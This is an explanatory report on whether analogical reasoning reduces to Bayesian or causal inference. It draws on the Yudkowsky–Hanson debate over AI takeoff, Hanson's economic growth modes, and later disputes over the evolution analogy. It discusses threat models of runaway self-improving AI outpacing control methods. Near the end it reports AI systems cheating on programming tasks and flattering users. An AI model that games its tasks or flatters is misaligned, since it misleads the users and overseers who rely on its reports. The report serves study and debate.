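# Does reasoning by analogy reduce to Bayesian or causal inference? The question and the Yudkowsky–Hanson dispute over AI

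## The question and the terms it needs

An argument from analogy infers that one thing has a feature because another thing that resembles it has that feature. Lawyers argue this way from precedent, and scientists do it when they guess how an untested substance will behave. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about what kind of inference it is. Some think it is a rough version of a better-understood kind, either Bayesian inference, which adjusts probabilities in light of evidence, or causal inference, which works out what produces what. Others think analogy can do things that neither of these can, above all when someone reasons from a familiar field into one that nobody yet has good concepts for. The question came up in 2008 during a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson about advanced artificial intelligence, because they could not agree which past events, if any,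 were similar enough to learn from.

### The form of the argument

Suppose a driver has a nearly new hatchback. A colleague has driven the same model for six years, and her clutch failed before 100,000 kilometres. The driver concludes that his own clutch will probably not last that distance either. The colleague's car is the source, the familiar case he reasons from, and his own car is the target, the less familiar case he wants to know about.

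The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form. S is similar to T in certain known respects; S has some further feature Q; therefore T has Q too, or something like Q. The conclusion does not follow with certainty. How much support it gets depends on the known likenesses and the known differences, which the philosopher Mary Hesse set side by side in a two-column table in 1966. For the two cars the table looks like this:

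| | Source: the colleague's car | Target: the driver's car |
|---|---|---|
| Known likenesses | Same model, same engine, silver paint | Same model, same engine, silver paint |
| Known difference | Mostly town driving | Mostly motorway driving |
| Inferred feature | Clutch failed before 100,000 km | Clutch will fail before 100,000 km |

Hesse read such tables in two directions. The horizontal relations are the likenesses and differences between the two cars. The vertical relations are between features of the same car, and they determine whether a likeness matters. Paint doesn't affect a clutch, so the silver is a surface similarity, meaning a likeness in features that need not matter to the outcome. Stop-start traffic wears a clutch, so the one known difference may count for more than all the likenesses together. Two things can also be alike in how their parts relate to one another, whatever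 the parts themselves look like. This is structural similarity, the basis of the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory.

Analogies also differ in what their conclusions claim. John Stuart Mill held in 1843 that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. But people often use an analogy only to show that an idea is worth considering. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noticed that a hollow charged shell exerts no electrical influence on its inside, recalled that gravity likewise vanishes inside a hollow shell of uniform density, and suggested that electrical force, like gravity, falls off with the square of the distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an argument that, if it worked, singled out one of many possible laws as worth investigating, without assigning it any probability. Mill's view fits easily into a theory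 of probability, while Priestley's argument is harder to fit. A Bayesian could still say that "worth investigating" just means "probable enough to justify the effort".

### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change one's confidence in a hypothesis. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds of H given E = odds of H × [ P(E if H is true) ÷ P(E if H is false) ]

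H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Let H be the hypothesis that the factory fits this model with a weak clutch. The driver initially gives H a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The evidence is that his colleague's clutch failed. Suppose a weak clutch has a 60% chance of failing before 100,000 kilometres and a sound one has a 10% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so the odds become 6 to 4, and the driver should now give H a probability of 60%.

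He can now work out the risk to his own car. Before he heard the news, the chance that his clutch would fail was 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20%. Afterwards it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%. The news about his colleague has doubled the risk he should expect, which is roughly what he concluded by analogy, in vaguer terms.

The calculation assumes that one hypothesis about the factory covers both cars and that the same failure rates apply to both, which is much of the analogy. The driver can relax this assumption. If motorway driving halves both rates, his forecast drops back to 20%. But he had to know already that the type of road matters and the paint does not, because the theorem does not supply that knowledge. A Bayesian can reply that we could learn which similarities matter by fitting a bigger model to the records of thousands of cars. That is a good answer for clutches, but it is harder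 to give when the target is the first of its kind.

### Causal models

A causal model is a description of what produces what, and it tells the user how the outcome changes if somebody alters a part. People usually draw it as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects:

worn driver's seat ← town driving → clutch wear → clutch failure

Town driving involves many short trips, so the driver gets in and out more often and the seat wears along with the clutch. A mechanic who sees a worn seat therefore has reason to suspect a worn clutch. But reupholstering the seat won't save the clutch, because no arrow runs from the seat to the clutch. To work out the effect of an intervention, one sets the altered variable to its new value, erases the arrows that pointed into it, and follows the arrows that lead out. Moving the car from town to motorway does affect clutch wear, because an arrow runs from the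 type of driving to the clutch.

A table of how often worn seats and worn clutches occur together would not distinguish the two cases. So "analogy reduces to Bayesian inference" and "analogy reduces to causal inference" are separate claims. The two kinds of inference still combine well in practice, because the causal arrows usually have probabilities attached, which Bayes' theorem can update. Hesse's vertical relations are often causal, which suggests why someone might want to explain analogy in terms of causes.

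### The debate over AI takeoff

In 2013 Hanson, an economist, was an associate professor at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2008 they argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. The institute later collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a very fast takeoff that happens in one place. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. They debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. There Yudkowsky framed the matter as a choice between two sources, asking whether the next big change would look more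 like the rise of human intelligence or more like the Industrial Revolution.

Much of the early exchange was about method and used two terms from the study of forecasting. An outside view is a prediction based on the outcomes of similar past cases, called the reference class. If the driver looked up two hundred cars of his model and found that eighty had needed a new clutch by 100,000 kilometres, his outside view would be a 40% chance that his car would too. An inside view is a prediction based on the details and workings of the case itself, like the one a mechanic makes after opening the gearbox housing and measuring the wear.

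In a post of 18 November 2008, Yudkowsky set out when he would trust the inside view and when he would trust the outside view. Engineers can precisely predict how each part of a moon rocket will behave, so they can calculate its path before anyone has launched one. He called this the strong inside view. The outside view does better on what he called "a barrel of causally similar problems", where people tend to be too optimistic and unforeseen troubles are common. He thought it fails for new things with new underlying causes, because people end up arguing over which past cases count as similar. That leaves a weak inside view, which involves picturing the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the support strongly favours one side. His example was an intervention of the kind just described. If engineers were made to think a million times faster, technological progress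 ought to speed up, though he would not say by how much.

Hanson rejected this choice. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, posted the next day, he argued that people who compare things are choosing among abstractions, which are descriptions that keep some features and drop the rest. He said the right abstraction depends on the purpose, so swinging a hammer calls for a different one than hanging it on a wall. He used "analogizing" for what people settle for when they cannot find a relevant abstraction. They attend to features that are commonly interesting and guess from those. When Yudkowsky insisted on causal modelling in the comments, Hanson answered that analogy and causal modelling are only two of many ways to reason with abstractions, so he did not reduce either to the other.

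Yudkowsky's reply, *Whence Your Abstractions?*, distinguished them again using the example of Socrates and the hemlock. One can predict that Socrates will die because other people who drank hemlock died, or one can predict it from his biochemistry and the way the poison acts on nerve and muscle, without ever having seen anyone drink it. One reader complained that this compared a five-year-old's reasoning with a college graduate's.

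### The commenter's claim

The question of reduction came from a commenter under Hanson's post, who described analogies as mappings between fields of knowledge that vary in accuracy. In the commenter's account, a totally inaccurate mapping is a bad analogy, and as a mapping approaches perfection, reasoning with it becomes nearly as accurate as Bayesian inference or causal modelling. The commenter concluded that "Bayesian reasoning is merely a special case of analogical reasoning". This would reduce Bayesian reasoning to analogy, the reverse of the reduction this report asks about. The commenter also thought the inaccuracy useful because it lets people move between fields that are not yet well defined.

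The limiting-case argument has two weaknesses. First, two methods can become equally accurate without either being a case of the other. A careful hand-drawn map and a satellite photograph may agree on every coastline, but the map is still not a kind of photograph. Second, it is unclear that a perfect mapping leads to Bayesian inference. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the equations for the two problems have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, within the limits of the idealisation, they can strictly deduce a value for the structure from one measured in the pipes. With a mapping that good, the inference from source to target doesn't need probabilities. Bayesian inference is useful when the mapping is in doubt, as it was with the two cars.

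A second argument in the same comment is meant to show that all valid reasoning is analogy. On this argument, we can reason only with concepts we already have, so to reason about something new we must extend them. Extending them requires mapping the new onto the old by likeness, which is analogy. Much of this may be true of how people acquire concepts, but it does not follow that every inference they then make is an analogy. For example, the driver may have learned what a clutch is by comparing clutches, but he is doing arithmetic when he multiplies 0.6 by 0.6.

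### Three meanings of "reduces"

The claim that analogy reduces to Bayesian or causal inference can mean at least three things. It can be a claim about warrant, that Bayesian or causal inference supplies all the justification an analogy gives its conclusion. It can be a claim about process, that when people draw an analogy, their minds carry out Bayesian or causal inference. Or it can be a claim about discovery, that Bayesian or causal inference could produce the new ideas that people get from analogies.

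A case from pharmacology shows how they differ. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing whether synthetic compounds similar in structure to morphine relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that the drug might also have morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

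The warrant for Schaumann's guess looks Bayesian. A curled tail is likely if a drug acts like morphine and very unlikely otherwise, given that no other drug had produced one. This large likelihood ratio may be enough to explain why the guess was reasonable. But Schaumann may not have computed any likelihoods; the tail may simply have reminded him of morphine. If so, the warrant claim is true of his inference and the process claim is false.

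The reverse can happen too. His brain might have weighed the probabilities correctly but started from a baseless conviction that any two drugs with similar structures have the same effects. The process would then be Bayesian, but correct arithmetic alone would not justify the conclusion, because the conclusion also depends on that conviction.

Discovery is a separate question from both. Schaumann was looking for drugs against spasms. Bayes' theorem shifts probability among hypotheses already on the list. If "this is a painkiller" was not on his list, the theorem could not have put it there, though it might justify the idea well once he had it. But a machine could score each new compound for every known effect of every known drug, and it would eventually have reached the painkiller hypothesis without being reminded of anything. That would make the discovery claim true for this case even if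 no human mind works that way.

People on both sides of the argument have often defended one of these claims in words that suit another. A reader of Yudkowsky's earlier post *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* argued that likeness deserves some weight because similar things often do have similar causes, unless there are signs that the causes differ. This is a claim about warrant, and it would hold even if nobody thought about causes while drawing an analogy. David Botting describes a school of philosophers for whom the source case only suggests a general claim, such as "this model has a weak clutch", and the general claim then justifies the inference about the target. On this view, analogy helps people find the general claim but plays no part in the justification. These philosophers have mostly deductive arguments in mind and don't appeal to probability, so a person can deny analogy any warrant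 of its own without being a Bayesian.

The process claim needs different evidence. *Analogy as Nonparametric Bayesian Inference over Relational Systems* (2020) presents a model that uses a familiar system to predict unobserved relations in a new one, and offers it as a computational-level account. In cognitive science, such an account describes the problem a mind faces and what a good solution would be, but doesn't specify the steps the mind takes to reach one. The model can therefore perform well without settling the process claim.

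Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing almost entirely about warrant. Both accepted that one can think of the Industrial Revolution when thinking about AI, but they disagreed about how much it should count. The commenter was interested in moving between half-defined fields, which is mainly a question of discovery, and neither man's argument about warrant was enough to settle it.

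## Yudkowsky's objections to reasoning from similarity

Yudkowsky made his case against similarity mainly in three blog posts from 2008: *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, from June, and *Failure by Analogy* and *The Weak Inside View*, both from November. He criticized predicting what a thing will do from what it resembles, and recommended asking how it works inside. He wrote that he had held this view since at least the age of fifteen, when he called it "simulation over similarity". Hanson answered that a lifelong feeling gives other people little reason to believe something, and that a few examples of failed analogies don't give them much more.

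### No law of similarity

Yudkowsky's main target was a claim he attributed to some builders of neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. The builder points out that the network is massively parallel, as the brain is, and expects it to be intelligent, as the brain is. Yudkowsky's objection runs as follows:

1. The network and the brain share one property, a massively parallel structure.
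2. The brain has a second property, intelligence.
3. To conclude that the network will be intelligent too, the builder needs a law by which things that share one property also share others.
4. There is no such law.
5. So the builder has no reason to expect intelligence.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong. Without a law the builder could be wrong, but so could anyone who argues from analogy or forecasts from past cases, and a likeness might still make the builder's conclusion more probable. Yudkowsky's objection to the choice of source is better. Earthworms have neurons too, so the builder could just as well compare the network with an earthworm and expect an earthworm's abilities. Yudkowsky added in November that brains may owe their performance to a long history of natural selection, and that neurons may just be the material evolution had available. These remarks have aged badly as forecasts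 about neural networks, but the logical point doesn't depend on their accuracy.

He contrasted the network with a computer chip. A chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that transistors arranged that way will carry it out, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. If the chip gives 5 for 2 + 2, the designer can look for the faulty step. A builder who relied on a likeness to the brain can't do this when the network turns out to be stupid, because he never worked out which part would produce the intelligence.

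One commenter tried to derive the missing law from Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. "Both things have A and B" is simpler than "both have A, but only one has B", so learning that two things share A is some evidence that they share B. Another commenter objected that complete identity is a very strong claim. The first agreed that identity is more probable than any one specific pattern of differences, but less probable than all such patterns combined.

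The razor provides little support, as a small calculation shows. Suppose X has properties 1 to 4, and all we know about Y is that it has property 1. Y could have any of eight combinations of the other three. If we make "Y has all three" twice as probable as each other combination, its probability is 2/9, and the chance that Y has property 2 is 5/9. But "Y has none of the three" is also very simple, as a further commenter in effect pointed out. If we double its weight too, the chance that Y has property 2 drops to one half. To infer more from a likeness, we need to know something about why X has its properties.

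In June, Hanson replied that what looks like surface similarity to Yudkowsky may look like a similarity of causal structure to someone who understands abstractions that Yudkowsky does not. This is a fair warning, since a beginner in physics might see nothing in common between a pendulum and an electrical circuit. But it doesn't show that any particular comparison is sound, and the person who claims to see a deeper similarity still has to explain what it is.

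Yudkowsky conceded that things alike in some ways are often alike in others. He added that, in the modern world at least, people who can safely rely on a resemblance generally know something about the mechanism behind it. This is close to saying that causal knowledge is what justifies an analogy, but "generally" allows for exceptions. In 1934 no pharmacologist knew how morphine acts on nerve cells, yet Schaumann made a good guess from the curled tails of his mice.

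### The "So what?" test

In *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky proposed testing a reasonable-sounding argument by imagining that Reality answers "So what?" and asking how shocked one could justifiably be. His example of a strong argument was a forecast of Mercury's position on 1 July 2009, based on centuries of observation and on general relativity. He would be indignant if the planet turned up in the orbit of Mars that day. His example of a weak argument was that house prices would not fall next year because they had not fallen in the past twenty years. Someone who believed this would have no right to be shocked if prices fell.

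Both forecasts extend a record of past observations. The astronomer also has a well-tested theory of what moves planets, which rules out Mercury jumping outwards on its own. The house buyer doesn't know what kept prices rising, and so can't tell whether the rise is about to stop. Yudkowsky thought arguments from similarity alone were usually weaker still, like that of an alchemist who tries to turn lead into gold by coating it with lemon glaze, because lemons and gold are both yellow.

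But surprise comes in degrees, which a Bayesian would measure by the probability the forecaster had given to being wrong. If the house buyer had put the chance that prices would fall at 10%, he should be mildly surprised when they did, and he would have done nothing unreasonable. On this reading, the test ranks arguments from strong to weak, and an analogy can be either or somewhere in between. Yudkowsky's own wording is consistent with this, since he called analogical reasoning of this type "a very weak form of understanding".

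### The aircraft and the bird

Inventors noticed that birds flap their wings and fly, so they built machines with flapping wings, which did not fly. Yudkowsky contrasted them with the Wright brothers, who also looked at birds but calculated that their aircraft would fly before they flew it. He was fairly confident that their final calculations did not refer to birds. The aircraft's wings generate lift by pushing air downwards, and it would fly just as high if birds had never existed.

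That last claim is true, but it is about causes, and birds can be evidence without being causes. In the earlier example, the driver's clutch would fail at the same moment even if his colleague had never bought a car. Her broken clutch still doubled the risk he should expect, because the same factory made both cars. Similarly, birds don't hold up aircraft, but they did show people who had no theory of lift that something heavier than air can fly.

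What the Wrights' calculation did was make the bird redundant. Once someone knows the lift, weight and thrust, the further news that the machine looks like a bird makes no difference:

P(flies | lift, weight, thrust, looks like a bird) = P(flies | lift, weight, thrust)

People who argue from analogy usually don't have the equivalent of those figures, so for them the resemblance may still be informative.

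Yudkowsky used the aircraft to pose a challenge to AI builders. The Wrights could have explained "flying" to someone who had never seen a bird as a heavy object leaving the ground and moving through the air without support. He then imagined an entrepreneur who estimates that the brain performs 10^17 operations per second and wants to buy a computer that fast, certain that intelligence will emerge from it. He asked whether the entrepreneur could explain, without mentioning brains, why that number is enough or what "human-equivalent intelligence" is. When Yudkowsky set a similar challenge in June, a commenter asked whether anyone then working on AI could meet it.

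Several readers defended analogy as a source of ideas. One called analogies "great guess generators" but said that checking a guess takes different work, because an analogy never makes anything true. Another thought it had been sensible to try flapping wings, since birds fly that way, as long as the inventor didn't assume they would work. These readers could accept nearly everything Yudkowsky said about whether analogies justify beliefs.

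Another objection was that the aircraft argument fails when the copy is precise enough. A bird simulated in enough physical detail would fly in the simulation, so a brain simulated in enough detail should think. Someone in the thread replied that this would probably work eventually, but doubted that researchers had ever reproduced a useful function of a neural circuit by copying its cells without understanding what the circuit did at a higher level.

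### One changed bit

Yudkowsky accepted that near-perfect copies allow something close to proof. Two deterministic computations with identical rules and data must give identical outputs. But if a single bit of the input changes, the outputs may have nothing in common. He concluded that one difference in internal structure can cancel any number of similarities.

Whether a small difference changes the outcome depends on the system. Cryptographers design some functions so that changing one bit scrambles the whole output, but changing one pixel leaves a photograph looking the same. To rely on an analogy, one needs some idea of how sensitive the outcome is to the differences between source and target.

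Yudkowsky came close to saying this himself when he listed the conditions in which analogy works badly. It is less likely to work when the two things are complex and dissimilar, when success requires narrow conditions, and when the reasoner knows little about the mechanism. Someone who has crossed a river on a fallen log can reasonably push another log across and try again, because most of the differences between the two logs don't matter. But he thought nobody could design a toaster oven this way.

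In reply to this post Hanson asked, "Aren't you just saying 'prefer better analogies'?" He wrote that the more fundamental the features two things share, the more likely they are to share others. He thought it foolish either to ignore similar cases or to expect too much of them. This advice is hard to tell apart from Yudkowsky's list, except that Hanson considered a better analogy still an analogy, while Yudkowsky thought that someone who understands the mechanism can stop comparing and calculate.

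Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics, where he said analogy works much better than it does in science. A mathematician who sees that a new proposition resembles an old one may borrow the old one's method of proof. He can then prove the new proposition, often without relying on the old one. He also finds out quickly which analogies fail, and nothing about the objects is hidden from him. One reader saw no reason to confine this to mathematics, since anyone can use an analogy as a guess and check it afterwards. Schaumann did this with his tests on animals, although he got experimental support rather than a proof. A forecaster of advanced AI is in a worse position than the mathematician or Schaumann, because he wants the answer before there is anything to test.

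### Moore's law and the engineers

*The Weak Inside View* explains more precisely what makes reasoning superficial. Yudkowsky said he worries when someone extends a pattern across a change in its causes and leaves that change out of the description. He placed the pattern at level N and its causes at level N−1.

His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors engineers can fit on a chip of a given size doubles roughly every eighteen months. Human engineers produced the doublings, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout the period on the graph. In 2008, Yudkowsky did not object to extending the graph to 2015, because people would still be doing the work. He objected to extending it past the point where machines far more intelligent than people take over the engineering. So he did not regard the graph itself as superficial.

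A commenter defended the graph. He said that chip designers already relied heavily on computers, yet the doubling time had not shortened because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. He added that people who had bet against the trend had lost their money. Yudkowsky replied that if the trend held for minds running a million times faster than ours, they would do ten million years of thinking in ten calendar years, and chips would improve by the same hundredfold as with human designers. He then admitted that he did not know how to continue the argument.

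Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, came back to the example. The paper is about whether an AI that improves its own design could keep doing so at an increasing rate. He recalled asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law kept the same slope even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered on the spot that superintelligent machines would be what kept the law going. Yudkowsky thought this got the order of causes backwards, and offered a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose the researchers themselves run on the chips they design, so that each doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of research:

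| Doubling | Speed of researchers | Months needed | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 18 | 18 |
| 2nd | 2× | 9 | 27 |
| 3rd | 4× | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| 4th | 8× | 2.25 | 33.75 |

The total approaches 36 months and never passes it, so on paper the chips become infinitely fast at that point. He also gave a continuous version. With human researchers, computing speed s grows in proportion to itself. If the researchers speed up along with the chips, it grows in proportion to its square:

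ds/dt = (ln 2 ÷ 18) × s²

Starting from s = 1, the solution is s = 1 ÷ (1 − t × ln 2 ÷ 18), which becomes infinite after about 26 months.

Yudkowsky did not believe these figures, because physical limits would intervene. He concluded only that faster researchers should beat the old trend. For the trend to continue unchanged, chips would have to become harder to design just as AIs started designing them, and he saw no reason to expect that coincidence.

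He also stated the obvious objection that, although anyone can count transistors, nobody has measured the "difficulty" of designing a chip or the "knowledge" of its designers, and other hidden quantities might give quite different answers. A commenter had proposed one in 2008, chipmakers' fear of falling behind their rivals. If that fear is why they improve their chips, a dominant AI without rivals might go on using old designs for a century. The commenter thought this unlikely, but it is also a causal account, and it leads to the opposite conclusion. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson preferred to use only concepts that had already proved useful on familiar matters, because new concepts are too easy to invent and too hard to check on unfamiliar matters.

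Causal reasoning can also fail when the mechanism is sound. Yudkowsky later discussed in writing, with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, what he had missed in his debate with Hanson. He said he had concentrated on AI that improves itself and overlooked a duller route to powerful systems, training them with far more computing power. He described his argument as correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that the argument had an unstated premise that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant, and that with this premise included the argument was incorrect. Yudkowsky accepted the point. A causal modeller has difficulty knowing which mechanism will matter first, which is similar to the problem critics see in the outside view, that people can't agree on which past cases to use.

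### Chain reactions and human evolution

Yudkowsky's own writing is full of comparisons. The 2013 paper illustrates its main question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006. Because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, the reaction doubled only every two minutes. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could raise k safely because he understood this, whereas he might have killed many students if he had just trusted the neutron graph to go on behaving as before.

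Yudkowsky used k for how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes. In a footnote he wrote that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that "No argument by analogy is intended". This is correct by the definition of an argument from analogy, so long as he never infers that AI will explode because uranium can. He used the uranium pile to state the possibilities, much as Priestley used gravity to find a law to investigate, and he needed other evidence to say which possibility was likely.

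He took much of that evidence from human evolution. His reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. Natural selection improved the brains of our ancestors without slowing down much. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
2. Natural selection works blindly and inefficiently, and its method stayed roughly the same throughout.
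3. So better brains did not become drastically harder to find over this range.
4. An AI that redesigns itself would bring growing ability to the problem, where natural selection brought only constant pressure.
5. So its progress should accelerate.

Yudkowsky drew a second argument from brain size. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. If better brain design had given our ancestors all the thinking they could use, evolution would have shrunk the brain to save energy. The brain grew instead, so better design must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists see the same pattern in lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light in total. Yudkowsky admitted that this argument shows the direction of the effect but provides almost no numbers.

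Yudkowsky called this causal evidence because he wanted to use it to test models of how ability grows with investment. The paper lists a range of growth records, including those of chess programs, chip factories, scientific publishing and human evolution, and their curves have different shapes. Yudkowsky refused to pick one of them as the curve AI would follow. He wanted a single model that fits all of them, so that each record could rule out some models. Human evolution, for instance, is evidence against any model in which each gain in intelligence needs a hundred times more hardware. An argument from analogy would instead pick the most similar record and copy its shape.

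Yudkowsky's argument is partly causal, but it also relies on a comparison between evolution and engineering, which critics have attacked. The fossil record shows how hard it was for mutation and selection to improve a brain. We can learn from it how hard it will be for an AI to improve a program only if we assume that the two difficulties are related. Yudkowsky said that they are almost certainly different and listed the relation between them as a separate problem.

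### Pope's objection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope attacks a related use of evolution. Some writers expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI systems' abilities that outpaces the methods for controlling them. They point out that human abilities rose very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope asks what caused that rise.

Pope answers that an animal passes on its genes, but almost everything it learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Culture let humans pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in ten thousand survived, Pope estimates, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. On this account, brains improved smoothly,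 and the sudden change was that some learning began to survive the individual's death.

AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, so they have no comparable store of lost learning to release. They spend most of their computing power on one large training run, and Pope doubts that all the preliminary tuning for GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, used as much as the final run. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns, who fit landmines in place of hubcaps. Their cars explode, but other manufacturers can't infer anything about their own cars from this. Pope thinks that if we know what caused the human jump, and AI development lacks that cause, we should leave evolution out of the forecast entirely, even as an illustration.

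This applies Yudkowsky's own rule about changes in underlying causes to his favourite source. Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, which could happen if AI systems speed up AI research, for example, but he thinks we should predict the effects from evidence about AI.

Yudkowsky had considered part of this objection ten years earlier. He asked whether humans had outdone chimpanzees mainly because language and writing let knowledge accumulate, a gain that might happen only once. He replied that AIs could copy whole skills from one another, which humans can't do, and that he was very sceptical that every big threshold lay in the past. This answers someone who thinks no large gains remain, but it is a weaker answer to Pope, who accepts that there may be large gains and denies only that we can infer from human evolution how suddenly they will come. Pope's case depends on how developers train AI,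 which can change. One commenter has since asked whether systems that reason at great length before answering bring back some of the two-level structure that Pope found only in evolution.

### The comparison in the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at his institute, use evolution to support a different conclusion, about what AI systems will want. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* summarises their argument: evolution selected us purely for reproductive fitness, yet we are happy to use condoms, so why should we expect an AI to end up wanting the goal its developers train it towards?

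In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile reply to the book, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) complain that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and that the central chapter offers almost no evidence from real AI systems. The three co-founded the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the matter, since by their own account critics say that their work will destroy the world. They grant that evolution and AI training both make repeated adjustments according to some objective. But they argue that natural selection can adjust only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. One would therefore expect a much closer match between what developers train for and what they get.

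This difference is causal, and it weakens the inference from evolution, but it doesn't show that the match will be close enough to be safe. To argue that it will, Barnett and colleagues turn to human learning, which they call a "more accurate analogy". A child who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. The essay on selective breeding also answers the book with another comparison. These critics looked for a better analogy, as Hanson recommended in 2008, and chose it on causal grounds, by asking what the process can adjust.

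The evolution comparison has defenders too. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, the pessimist, Doomimir, says he keeps mentioning evolution because it is our only example of an outer optimisation process producing an inner general intelligence. He knows that training differs from natural selection but thinks the differences don't affect his conclusion. Being the only example is a good reason to study evolution, but it also means that we have no other cases to show which of its features are typical.

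Another defender made the more modest claim, in an online exchange, that thinking about evolution helps people notice features of AI training that make unwanted goals more likely, and that they can stop thinking about evolution once they have noticed them. On this view, any justification has to come from facts about training rather than from the comparison.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some facts of that kind. According to Barnett and colleagues, an online appendix to the book lists six kinds of misbehaviour in existing systems, including regular cheating on programming tasks by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such misbehaviour is to be expected if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating and flattery are thoroughly human failings, and that the list fits human-like drives better. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have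 to find out why the model cheats, and the history of hominid brains would not help them do that.

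## Hanson's comparison of AI with past economic transitions

In September 1998, ten years before the blog debate, Hanson asked Yudkowsky on a mailing list where his conclusions about self-improving AI came from, "if not by analogy with other intelligence growth processes". Hanson thought human history showed that people make the easy big improvements first, that the whole economy improves together, and that most growth comes from many small gains. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) that this was no time for reasoning by analogy. Evolution had improved humans, whereas an AI would improve itself, and he expected sudden leaps separated by bottlenecks. The first version of Hanson's statistical model of economic history is dated three days later.

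### The growth-mode model

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson tried to describe two million years of economic history as a few long periods of exponential growth, which he called growth modes. In each mode, output doubles at regular intervals.

There are no economic accounts from the Stone Age, so Hanson used estimates that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population size. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so a world with twice as many people produced about twice as much. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer estimates, based partly on genetic evidence, that went back to two million BC. The revised 2000 paper uses 54 data points.

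He fitted two models to them. One simply adds several exponentials together. A mode that grows quickly but starts very small makes no visible difference for a long time, and then it overtakes the rest. The other model lets the modes interact, using a formula that economists apply to things that can partly replace one another:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the contribution of the old mode and y is that of the new one. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the switch from old to new sharper, and an a between 0 and 1 makes it more gradual. The best fit had an a of 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the move from farming to industry. Hanson found this plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

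This second model, which Hanson preferred, gives the following modes:

| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The top row describes the size of the largest animal brains rather than economic growth. Hanson included it because he thought the human economy could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a big enough brain. The 6.3 years in the bottom row is the doubling time the economy was heading towards, which Hanson inferred from the shape of the curve rather than observed. In 2000 the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and 2020 was still in the future. In this model, the move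 to industry is so gradual that the new mode had not yet overtaken the old one by then.

### How fast the next mode might grow

To make a forecast, Hanson assumed the next speed-up would come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. He divided 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups and got doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. At two weeks per doubling, the world economy would grow about 67 million-fold in a year. Hanson called the estimate "remarkably precise" and the growth rate amazingly fast.

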